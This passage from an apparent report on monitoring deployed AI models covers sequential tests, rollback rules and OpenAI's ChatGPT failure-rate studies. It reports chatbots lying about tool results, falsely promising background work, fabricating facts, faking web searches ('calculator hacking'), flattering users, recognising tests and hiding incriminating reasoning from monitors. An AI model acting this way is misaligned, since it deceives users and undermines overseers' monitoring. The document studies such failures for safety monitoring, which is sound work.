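To create changes for the test to detect, the researchers retrained three small open models on unsafe answers and saved ten increasingly altered versions of each. They gave the models prompts from a public collection for studying toxic text and scored the answers with an automatic toxicity rater, so the test needed no human labels. When set to tolerate no difference, the test detected even the least altered versions of one model, Llama 3, within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that differed more.

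When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the test raised a false alarm in at most one of 24 runs. These runs are weak evidence for the 5% limit, because a test with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would do as well 29% of the time. The mathematical proof is better evidence.

A second experiment replaced Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model. The average translation score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 0.17 to 0.30. The researchers set the tolerance at the difference that a more detailed prompt makes to Llama 3, and the test still detected the switch in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

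The tolerance is hard to set, however. Richter and colleagues estimate the difference between two versions with the same kind of network, and for the more heavily altered models the estimate kept growing until they ran out of prompts, so a given tolerance has no fixed meaning. In one experiment with a tolerance, the test raised false alarms in 3 of 24 runs at two settings. Even with exactly the right tolerance, three or more false alarms in 24 runs could occur by chance up to 12% of the time.

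A developer who ships a fix expects the faulty behaviour to change, so this test is most useful for checking that no other behaviour has changed. Richter and colleagues warn that it is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A failure that occurs on very few prompts poses the same difficulty.

### Detecting a failure rate above a limit

Many changes in behaviour or in the mix of users are harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argued that a monitor should ignore these and raise an alarm only when the error rate has risen too far. Their method requires the correct answers to at least some cases to become available after the model has responded. It tracks the average error rate since release, and this average can hide a recent rise.

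In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test the claim that the current error rate is at or below 10% by betting against it, allowing a 10% chance of a false alarm. In one experiment, an image classifier flagged pictures unlike those in its training data, and the researchers raised the share of such pictures by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. Two other experiments used gradual changes, one in satellite images from the five years after the training data ended and the other in readings from a ship's turbine as it wore out. In each experiment, they monitored about a hundred settings of the model's decision threshold over 50 runs.

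The table compares the betting test with a simple alternative that raises an alarm whenever the average error rate exceeds 10% over the last 365 cases for the satellite images, or the last 50 for the others. Each step brought one labelled case, so the delay is also the number of labels used after the rate passed the limit.

| Data | Delay, recent average | Settings with too many false alarms, recent average | Delay, betting test |
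|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar pictures | 77 | 71% | 349 |
| Satellite images | 137 | 3% | 239 |
| Ship's turbine | 146 | 9% | 394 |

A setting had too many false alarms if more than 10% of its runs raised one. The betting test raised no false alarms in these runs. The recent average also looks faster than it is, because an alarm that comes too early counts as a negative delay.

The betting test raised no false alarms, although its design allowed 10%, which suggests that it was more cautious than necessary and therefore slower. Larger batches shortened the delay but used more labels. With ten labels per step instead of one, the delay on unfamiliar pictures fell from 349 steps to 176, while the number of labels rose from 349 to 1,760. Discarding old evidence required no extra labels and sometimes shortened the delay more. On the turbine data, the delay was 1,416 steps with the full history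 and 394 with the 50-case window.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the size of each error as well as whether there was one. Their monitor ranks each new error among errors on earlier cases. The rank p is near 0 for an unusually large error and near 1 for an unusually small one. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere in between, and the monitor bets against this by multiplying its evidence score by

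1 + s(p − 0.5),

with s equal to −1, 0 or 1. When the mix of inputs changes, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, so a harmless change is less likely to cause an alarm.

The researchers compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking on three public datasets, after changing how the inputs relate to the right answers. The figures show the average number of labelled cases between the change and the alarm over 200 runs. The lifetime guarantee allows a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while the restarting versions allow one false alarm every 20,000 cases on average.

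| Data | WATCH, lifetime | Risk tracking, lifetime | WATCH, restarting | Risk tracking, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With the lifetime guarantee, WATCH needed less than a third as many cases as risk tracking. Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods restarted their evidence. A developer already using risk tracking might therefore gain more from switching to restarts than from switching to WATCH.

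An older ranking monitor without the reweighting was as fast as WATCH, but it raised more unnecessary alarms. When the researchers changed the mix of people in the medical data after the 500th of 3,000 cases, in a way that did not make the predictions less reliable, the older monitor raised an alarm but WATCH did not. In a test on pictures, WATCH raised an alarm only under the most severe change in brightness, not under the mild and moderate ones.

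The central theorem behind WATCH originally lacked a necessary assumption, and Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations. The corrected theorem covers the experiments they had reported, so those results remain valid. The error is still a reason to try a new monitor on simulated data before relying on its stated guarantee.

### Using fewer human labels

Amoukou and colleagues (2024) adapted risk tracking to work without labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object, in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, that the false-alarm guarantee then depends on how well the deployed model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is hard to check. They add that methods without labels typically need many more cases.

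The researchers' own monitor uses prediction-powered inference to combine a few true labels with many model labels. At each step it receives one case with a true label and 15 with only a model's label. It raises an alarm when the average error rate since monitoring began is clearly above the rate before release plus a tolerance. In the main experiments, they allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which would be high for a monitor that triggers rollbacks.

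The first experiment gradually added noise to images, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor using only the true labels. A monitor using no true labels never raised one.

In the second experiment, a small language model answered questions from public tests. From step 200, the researchers gave it questions that another model had failed to answer, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using only true labels did so at about step 530. In separate runs without a harmful change, the combined monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

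Each step used one true label, so the combined monitor saved 30 to 40 true labels out of several hundred. The saving depended on the quality of the model labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and a weight that adapted to its accuracy, the alarm came at step 450, which cut the delay after the limit was passed by about a third, from 250 steps to 170. With the weakest labelling model and a fixed weight, the alarm came at step 528, so the model labels saved almost nothing.

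### Judging one conversation at a time

A monitor of the failure rate can raise an alarm only after some failures have reached users. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study monitors that check an answer while the model is still producing it, so that the service can stop the answer partway. A second model gives the unfinished answer a safety score at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold.

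To set the threshold, the developer collects n sound examples from the same kind of traffic and counts how many of them, k, each possible threshold would wrongly flag. The developer then chooses the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the permitted false-alarm rate.

The researchers compared such thresholds with e-valuator, a sequential test that learns the usual distribution of scores at each step and turns it into an e-process. They set the permitted false-alarm rate at levels from 5% to 50%. On mathematics problems, where Claude Haiku 4.5 got 10% wrong and an older Mistral model got 74% wrong, the simple thresholds caught a comparable number of wrong solutions and flagged them earlier, after about half of the solution. The anytime-valid version of e-valuator caught the most at low permitted false-alarm rates, but on the Mistral model it raised more false alarms than permitted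 at the 5% and 10% settings.

A version of e-valuator caught the most failures in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the thresholds caught the most in a dataset of single exchanges. The quality of the safety score made more difference than the choice of method. On the single exchanges, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers when they used a scoring model trained for that task. On the conversations, where they used a general safety classifier, they missed more than a fifth. On the mathematics problems, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, replacing the scoring model with the answering model's own confidence cut the detection rate from over 90% to about 50%.

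These results are consistent with those of Timans and colleagues, whose simple threshold on the recent average raised far too many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate their threshold on whole answers and conversations, which accounts for repeated checks within each one. A developer can collect thousands of finished conversations for calibration, but not thousands of finished deployments, so a sequential test is still the safer choice for monitoring a failure rate over months.

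The thresholds also depend on the calibration examples resembling current traffic, so the developer should recalibrate after a fix. Even a well-calibrated threshold can produce too many false alarms when failures are rare. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 500,000 false alarms a day. If 1 in 10,000 conversations fails, the service has only 1,000 real failures a day. To limit false alarms to 1 in 10,000 sound conversations, the formula requires at least 9,999 sound calibration examples, even if the threshold flags none of them.

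### Letting an auditor look for failures

Human testers usually choose their next prompt after seeing the result of the last one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) provides tests that remain valid when prompts are chosen this way. One is a test of the assumption that the system has no failure modes, and the other is a test of the assumption that the auditor will find one. The system fails the audit if the evidence refutes the first assumption and passes if it refutes the second. If the evidence refutes neither, the result is inconclusive. In an experiment with a language-model system that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes, the evidence showed that the system was not robust.

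After a fix, such an audit could show that the failure still occurs, probably with fewer prompts than a random sample would need. It can't show how often users encounter the failure, because the auditor looks for prompts that cause it.

### From one failure in ten to one in 10,000

The error rates in these experiments are far higher than a developer hopes to see after a fix, when a chatbot may fail in only one in 10,000 conversations, or even fewer. Timans and colleagues set their limit at 10%, and the predictions that Prinster and colleagues monitor are meant to miss the right answer up to 10% of the time. The Llama 3 versions in the toxicity experiments had average scores of roughly 0.07 to 0.11.

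Ignoring overshoot, the Wald test described earlier takes about 20 cases on average to detect a rise from 10% to 30%, but about 23,000 to detect a rise from 1 to 3 in 10,000, which is also a tripling.

The behavioural audit would also need far more than hundreds of prompts. Suppose it marks each answer 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The evidence score then changes only when exactly one version fails on a prompt. Richter and colleagues cap the network's output so that each such prompt less than doubles the score, which means it takes at least five of them to reach 20. If the failure rate rises from 1 to 3 in 10,000, the audit would need about 57,000 prompts on average even with the best possible bets, and both versions would have to answer every one.

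WATCH would have more trouble, since two extra failures in 10,000 cases hardly affect the ranks. With the bets used in the experiments, its evidence score would typically not grow at all. The language-model experiment by Zhang and colleagues used about 500 true labels before the alarm. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 500 random conversations would have only a 5% chance of including even one failure.

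The false-alarm guarantees apply to rare failures if their assumptions hold, because the proofs do not require a high failure rate, but the delays and label savings measured in the experiments do not. The experiments also mostly treated dataset answers or automatic scores as correct, so they give little idea of how grader errors would affect each monitor.

None of the experiments followed a released AI product through a fix. The retrained models in the behavioural audit come closest, but the researchers made them worse on purpose and tested them on a fixed set of public prompts. A developer could run a more relevant experiment on its own stored logs. It could take a log in which reviewers have already estimated the failure rate, add known failures starting on a chosen day so that the rate rises from 1 to 3 in 10,000, and run each monitor on the altered log. Repeating this many times would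 show how long each monitor takes to detect the increase, given the developer's own traffic and its grader's usual errors.

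## Failure rates measured in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has published two sets of measurements from ChatGPT that come closer than those experiments to tracking a released product through a fix. One compares ChatGPT before and after an update meant to help people in mental distress. The other tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour across four successive models.

### The October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's guidelines became 65% to 80% less common. The table compares the estimates from live traffic with results from two tests on hard cases.

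| Type of conversation | Share of all messages | Fall in bad responses, live traffic | Fall found by clinicians, hard cases | Acceptable responses in automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.05% | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

The message shares measure how often users show possible signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT answers well. OpenAI doesn't say what share of those messages got a bad answer, so outsiders can't work out the residual failure rate. If a fifth of the answers about psychosis or mania had been bad before the update, a 65% fall would leave 0.7 bad answers per 100,000 messages, compared with 1.75 if half had been bad.

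OpenAI also gives no counts or confidence intervals for the live figures. A random sample of a million messages would contain only about 100 with signs of psychosis or mania. If graders found 20 bad answers in such a sample from before the update and 7 in one from after, that would be a 65% fall, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 87%. OpenAI may have used far more data, or a filter to find relevant conversations, but readers can't tell how precise its published estimate is.

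The company warns that, to get useful recall from its detection system, it has to accept lower precision, the share of flagged conversations that are relevant. As with the graders described earlier, even a very accurate detector can produce more false flags than correct ones when relevant conversations are this rare.

These errors affect the message shares more directly than the percentage reductions. Wrongly flagged messages don't change the ratio of the failure rates before and after the update if ChatGPT answers them well both times. Missed conversations are more worrying, because a detector that recognises only obvious distress would overstate the improvement if the update helped less with subtle cases.

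The clinicians found smaller falls, of 39% to 52%, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the live figures compare it with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15. The two sets of figures therefore don't contradict each other. Taken at face value, they would imply that the August model gave bad answers 1.4 to 2.9 times as often as GPT-4o. That is possible, but the clinicians rated deliberately difficult cases, so the difference may come from the cases or the graders instead.

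Disagreement among the clinicians could account for some of it. They agreed on whether a response was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as two raters would if each independently made errors 15% of the time. At that error rate, a true fall in bad responses from 40% to 16% would be measured as a fall from 43% to 26%, so a 60% reduction would look like a 39% reduction.

The automated tests have the opposite problem and can exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A model that answers the same prompt differently each time will do better on some of its old failures by luck. The largest gains came on the two new tests, for mental health and emotional reliance. On the older self-harm tests, bad responses fell by 44% to 47%.

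Even a precise estimate from live traffic would not show why the failure rate fell. OpenAI attributes the fall in suicide and self-harm conversations to the new model and additional safeguards, and around the same time it began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. It doesn't say whether any users stayed on the August version while others used the new one. If it compared August traffic with October traffic, the start of the school year alone could have changed who was using ChatGPT.

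### Predicting live rates by replaying conversations

Williams and colleagues describe their measurements in much more detail. They wanted to know whether a developer can predict live failure rates before a release. In their method, called deployment simulation, they take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A model grader with fixed instructions labels these replies, and the share labeled as failures is the predicted failure rate. After the release, the same grader labels replies from live traffic.

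The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It covered only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content or unsafe handling of vulnerable users. The others are mostly forms of deception, including the false promise of background work described in the first section.

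The researchers registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for six of the categories.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
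| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, but it missed a 2.5-fold rise in replies that encouraged emotional reliance, one of the problems OpenAI had worked on in October. The rise shows that a developer can't assume a type of failure will stay under control from one release to the next. It doesn't mean that the October fix had worn off, because OpenAI had updated the default model and not the Thinking models.

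OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction across the GPT-5 series was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Predicted and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation overstates how good the predictions were, because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's live rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both methods.

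The researchers' first hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this simple assumption of no change, and the data did not support it. They scored each prediction p against K failures in N live replies with

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

which is smallest on average when p equals the true rate. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). Common failures dominate this average. Without fabricated facts, where the prediction was less than half the live rate, the simulation would have come out ahead. The registered GPT-5.2 rate for that category had also contained a copying error, 74 instead of 267.7, which had favoured the simulation until the researchers corrected it.

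The simulation gave better estimates than OpenAI's usual test set of hard prompts, described in the first section, for six of nine kinds of banned content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation was most useful for large changes. When the live rate of a kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the usual test set did so in 7. But a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the test set 16 times.

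### The miss on calculator hacking

The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in live traffic was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

A developer who had tried to fix calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 would have expected an 85% fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 replies, but the rate tripled. On a service with 10 million replies a day, the developer would have expected 170 cases a day and would have seen 3,520.

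To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations through the simulation. The users' messages were the same, so any remaining gap between simulated and live rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without that problem, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect they generated replies with different software from the live service, and say they have since corrected this.

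Simulating tools is harder, because a coding agent may read files, change them and call outside services hundreds of times. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have these aids, the simulated session was chosen only 11.6% of the time.

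The researchers also checked the live data for misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misalignment above about 2.9 cases per 100,000 replies, and their automated audit found none. At that rate, 700,000 replies would contain 20 cases on average and almost certainly at least 10. The conclusion therefore depends on the audit never missing a type with 10 or more cases. The evidence for this assumption is limited. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

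OpenAI has since used such predictions in its release documents. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056% of the model's replies would potentially break the harassment policy, and warns that some of its estimates have significant biases. OpenAI expects users to see a lower rate because other safeguards also act on the replies.

### Variation within one version

Williams and colleagues found that a typical category's failure rate changed more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, changes between models were larger, so the biggest shifts tended to come with new models.

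Some of the variation within a model's lifetime must be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week, so at a rate of 16 per 100,000, graders would find about four false promises of background work in a typical week. Sampling error alone could easily halve or double the rate measured in a given week. OpenAI's changes to the standing instructions may account for some of the rest.

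Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of such promises fell from 16.0 to 8.3 per 100,000. Given the sample sizes, these rates correspond to roughly 32 failures in 200,000 conversations and 58 in 700,000, a difference that sampling error is unlikely to explain. But a significance test on these counts assumes that each version has one fixed rate. If the rate also drifts from week to week, the test can't distinguish an improvement in the model from a temporary dip.

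The problem is worse when a developer ships a fix because the failure rate looks bad. Suppose a model's typical rate is 20 per 100,000, and in two weeks out of three the rate is within a factor of 1.5 of that, between about 13 and 30. A developer who responds to the worst of four weeks will typically see a rate of about 30. The next week's rate will typically be back near 20, so a fix that does nothing will appear to cut failures by a third.

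Reviewing more conversations doesn't solve this. With a million graded conversations from each of those weeks, the developer would find about 300 failures before the fix and 200 after, and would be even more confident in the wrong conclusion. If weeks vary independently with drift of this size, the failure rate would have to fall by about two thirds from one week to another to stand out from ordinary fluctuation. By that standard, OpenAI's 80% fall in bad responses to emotional reliance stands out, while the two 65% falls are borderline. Averaging four weeks before the fix and four weeks after would lower the required fall to about 43%.

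Longer periods, however, give the traffic more time to change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. After September 2024, the collection contains many more conversations that look like automated requests, with the same opening text repeated at least 100 times. The researchers left the later data out of their main results. A developer who shipped a fix that month and compared failure rates before and after it would have been comparing two different kinds of use.

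### Keeping some users on the old version

A concurrent randomised holdout separates the effect of a fix from drift. When the developer releases the new version, it keeps a randomly chosen control group of users on the old one for a few weeks, and the same graders review conversations from both groups. A school holiday or a news event then affects both failure rates, so the difference between them estimates the effect of the fix.

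Suppose the rate was 30 per 100,000 before the release. Afterwards it is 18 among users with the new version and 20 in the holdout. The fix lowered the rate by 10%, from 20 to 18, because the rate fell to 20 without it. Comparing the rates before and after the release would overstate the effect of the fix as a 40% fall.

The holdout can be small, because the number of graded conversations usually limits precision. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a holdout of 5% of users would produce about 500,000 a day. If the fix halves the failure rate from 20 to 10 per 100,000, the sequential test described earlier needs roughly 180,000 graded conversations from each version. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 18 per 100,000 would require grading more than 7 million conversations from each version.

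In the example where the fix halves the failure rate, the users who keep the faulty version would together have about 50 extra failures a day. This may be acceptable when the failure is a false promise of background work, but it is hard to justify for conversations about suicide. A gradual release gives a similar comparison without keeping anyone on the faulty version for long, provided that the developer chooses at random who gets the new version first.

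Random assignment doesn't correct every error. A grader may still misread the new version's style. Both groups also need the same standing instructions, unless the instructions are part of the fix. Assigning whole users is better than assigning single conversations, because someone who has just had a bad experience with one version may treat the other differently.

OpenAI appears to have run some live comparison of this kind in 2026. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's document for that August's update, reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of one new model's replies broke policy, up from 3.3% for its predecessor. But OpenAI did not observe an increase in undesirable responses during "online experimentation", and it promised to investigate the discrepancy.

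The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the live result may well be the better guide, but OpenAI does not report its design, counts or intervals. In the GPT-5 series, graders found about 5 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies. If OpenAI had reviewed 20,000 replies from each version, even a tripling of that rate would typically have produced only three failures, compared with one.

### How often models recognise tests

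A live comparison also avoids the risk that the model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Williams and colleagues measured the size of this difference between tests and real use. GPT-5.2 produced the replies in every setting. Separate copies of it then judged whether each conversation was a test, and monitors read the reasoning behind each reply.

| Source of conversations | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
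|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend, and reward hacking means gaming the score on a task. The last column counts reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. In live traffic, many conversations wrongly identified as tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

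In the first column, the model recognised tests largely from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a typical test name. The other two columns are more relevant here because recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted and acting on it. The monitors judged that reasoning about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. But the study doesn't measure how much the failure rates would have changed if the model had not noticed it was being tested.

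These figures describe one model. Forkast reports that the testing company Apollo Research found explicit remarks about alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. A model that makes fewer such remarks may still recognise just as many tests.

### The limits of an observed rate

An observed live rate can show that a failure still occurs and roughly how often graders find it. The 58 or so false promises in GPT-5.4's traffic are enough to show that OpenAI had not eliminated them. At 8.3 per 100,000 replies, a service that sends 10 million replies a day would still make about 830 false promises a day. Observed rates can also show which failures are common enough to deserve attention first. Without a control group, they can't show that a particular fix caused a change.

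For several kinds of deception, the rate also depends on what the model reveals in its reasoning. Williams and colleagues count a fabricated fact only when the reasoning indicates that the model knows the statement is untrue. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, the measured rate can fall while users receive just as many false statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A fall in the measured rate of fabricated facts would therefore be weaker evidence of improvement for Astra than for GPT-5.4.

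All these rates come from OpenAI, which chose the categories and ran the graders. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to check how well public conversations predict their own models' live behaviour, which would help outsiders compare companies.

Outsiders can track changes in a company's chatbot by sending it the same prompts every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used this method before and after the French company Mistral changed its chatbot in September 2026. On five of eight measures, every daily result after the change fell outside the range of the earlier results. The chatbot's judgments had become more cautious, although the main change users could see was a renamed option.

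The same study found several unusual days for Claude Opus 5 in the week before Anthropic released its successor. The prompts stayed the same, so a change in what users were asking can't explain those days. But the researchers picked them out after seeing the data, so the pattern could be chance. Repeating the same prompts daily can detect a change in a chatbot's answers to them, but it can't measure how often real users encounter a failure.

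## Rollback rules and cases of fixes followed after release

An estimate of the residual failure rate protects users only if someone acts on it. A team that has worked on a release for weeks can easily find a reason to wait another day for more data. A trigger is a rule, written before the release, that specifies what action to take if a given result occurs.

### Writing the rule in advance

The table gives an example for the chatbot that promises to carry on working in the background.

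| Part of the trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of conversations with a false promise, according to a frozen grader and human checks |
| Threshold | 1 in 10,000 |
| Test | Sequential test against a feared rate of 3 in 10,000, checked daily, with an alarm at a score of 20 |
| Action | Switch off long tasks within an hour, then decide whether to roll back |
| Who decides | The engineer on call, without further approval |

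Unless the rollback rule fixes the metric and threshold in advance, the team can later switch to a measure that still looks good or raise the threshold after seeing the failure count. An anytime-valid test lets the team check the results at any point, so no one can dismiss an alarm by arguing that someone looked too soon. If the rule names one person who can order a rollback, an alarm on Saturday doesn't have to wait for Monday's meeting. The rule also needs a minimum number of reviewed conversations per day, because a broken logging system also produces no recorded failures.

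### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose the new version fails at a rate r and the old one at a rate r₀, on N occasions a day. Each failure does harm h, a proper repair will take T days, and reverting costs C, including the improvements that users lose in the meantime. Reverting is better than waiting for the repair if

(r − r₀) × N × T × h > C, or r > r₀ + C/(N × T × h).

If a service handles 10 million conversations a day, a repair takes a week, each failure does $20 of harm and reverting costs $140,000, the rollback threshold is 1 extra failure per 10,000 conversations above the old rate. If each failure did $2,000 of harm, the threshold would be 1 extra failure per million.

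The developer doesn't know r exactly, but the expected harm depends only on the average of r under the developer's current beliefs. So the developer doesn't need to be 95% sure that r is above the threshold before acting.

The certainty a developer needs before reverting a new version depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the new version is bad, H the net harm of leaving a bad version in place, and C the harm of reverting a sound one. Reverting is better when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed C/H.

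In Wald's test, the evidence score multiplies the prior odds that a release is bad. If one release in 20 is bad, the odds start at 1 to 19, and a score of 20 brings them to just over even. The usual alarm threshold of 20 is therefore about right when leaving a bad version in place does as much harm as an unnecessary rollback. If it does nine times as much harm, the developer should act at a score of about 2. At that threshold, though, the test guarantees only that no more than about half of sound releases will trigger a false alarm. The developer could therefore reserve more disruptive actions for higher scores, for example by not giving the new version to more users at a score of 2, restricting the affected feature at 5 and rolling back at 20.

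### When a rollback restores the old failure

After a fix, the earlier version still has the original fault, so r₀ may be high. Suppose the old chatbot made false promises in 20 of every 100,000 conversations. The fix cuts this to 5, but the new version also deletes users' data in 3 of every 100,000. Both failures occur only in long tasks, which make up a tenth of the 10 million daily conversations.

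| Choice | False promises a day | Deletions a day | Requests refused a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the new version | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| Roll back | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off long tasks | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Rolling back prevents 300 deletions but causes 1,500 more false promises, so it is worthwhile only if a deletion is more than five times as harmful as a false promise. If a deletion is 20 times as harmful, rolling back is better than keeping the new version, and switching off long tasks is better still, provided that refusing a request is less than 1/500 as harmful as a false promise.

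A developer can often make the restriction narrower, such as by turning off one tool or requiring the user to approve deletions. Pausing the whole system is a last resort for when neither version is acceptable. A restriction also stops the developer from collecting data about the failure, since a tool that is switched off can't delete files. To find out whether a repair has worked, the developer has to turn the feature back on for a few users first.

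### Canary releases

In a canary release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users and monitors it before releasing it more widely. Lindon and colleagues at Netflix describe an anytime-valid sequential test for such releases in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022). Users are randomly assigned to the new or the current software over the same period. The test compares the whole distribution of a measurement, such as the delay before a video starts, so it can detect a change that affects only the slowest connections.

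Netflix measures delay on every video, but chatbot failures are much rarer, and someone has to grade conversations to find them. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a canary of 10,000 conversations a day has one failure a day on average. It has none on 37% of days and at least two on 26%, so the developer can learn almost nothing from a single day's count. If the new version triples the rate and the developer already knows the normal rate, the sequential test described earlier needs about 26,000 graded conversations, or just under three days. Comparing the canary with an equally large control group on the old version would take nearly six days, before allowing for overshoot.

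Releasing the new version to everyone wouldn't speed up detection unless the developer could also grade more conversations. With 10,000 graded a day, the alarm takes three days either way. But in that time the canary produces about eight failures, while a full release on a service with 10 million daily conversations produces about 8,000.

Some failures take longer to appear than a canary lasts. Engineers therefore add a soak period, a minimum time that a change stays with the small group even if nothing seems wrong.

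### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the rollout began on April 24 and finished on April 25. After watching early use over the weekend, the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

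The quantitative evidence had supported the release. OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. The company went with the metrics over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

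With a larger canary, OpenAI would probably have made the same mistake with more confidence, because those users would have liked the flattery too. User approval had helped to clear the release, and OpenAI believes it also helped to cause the problem, because the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training.

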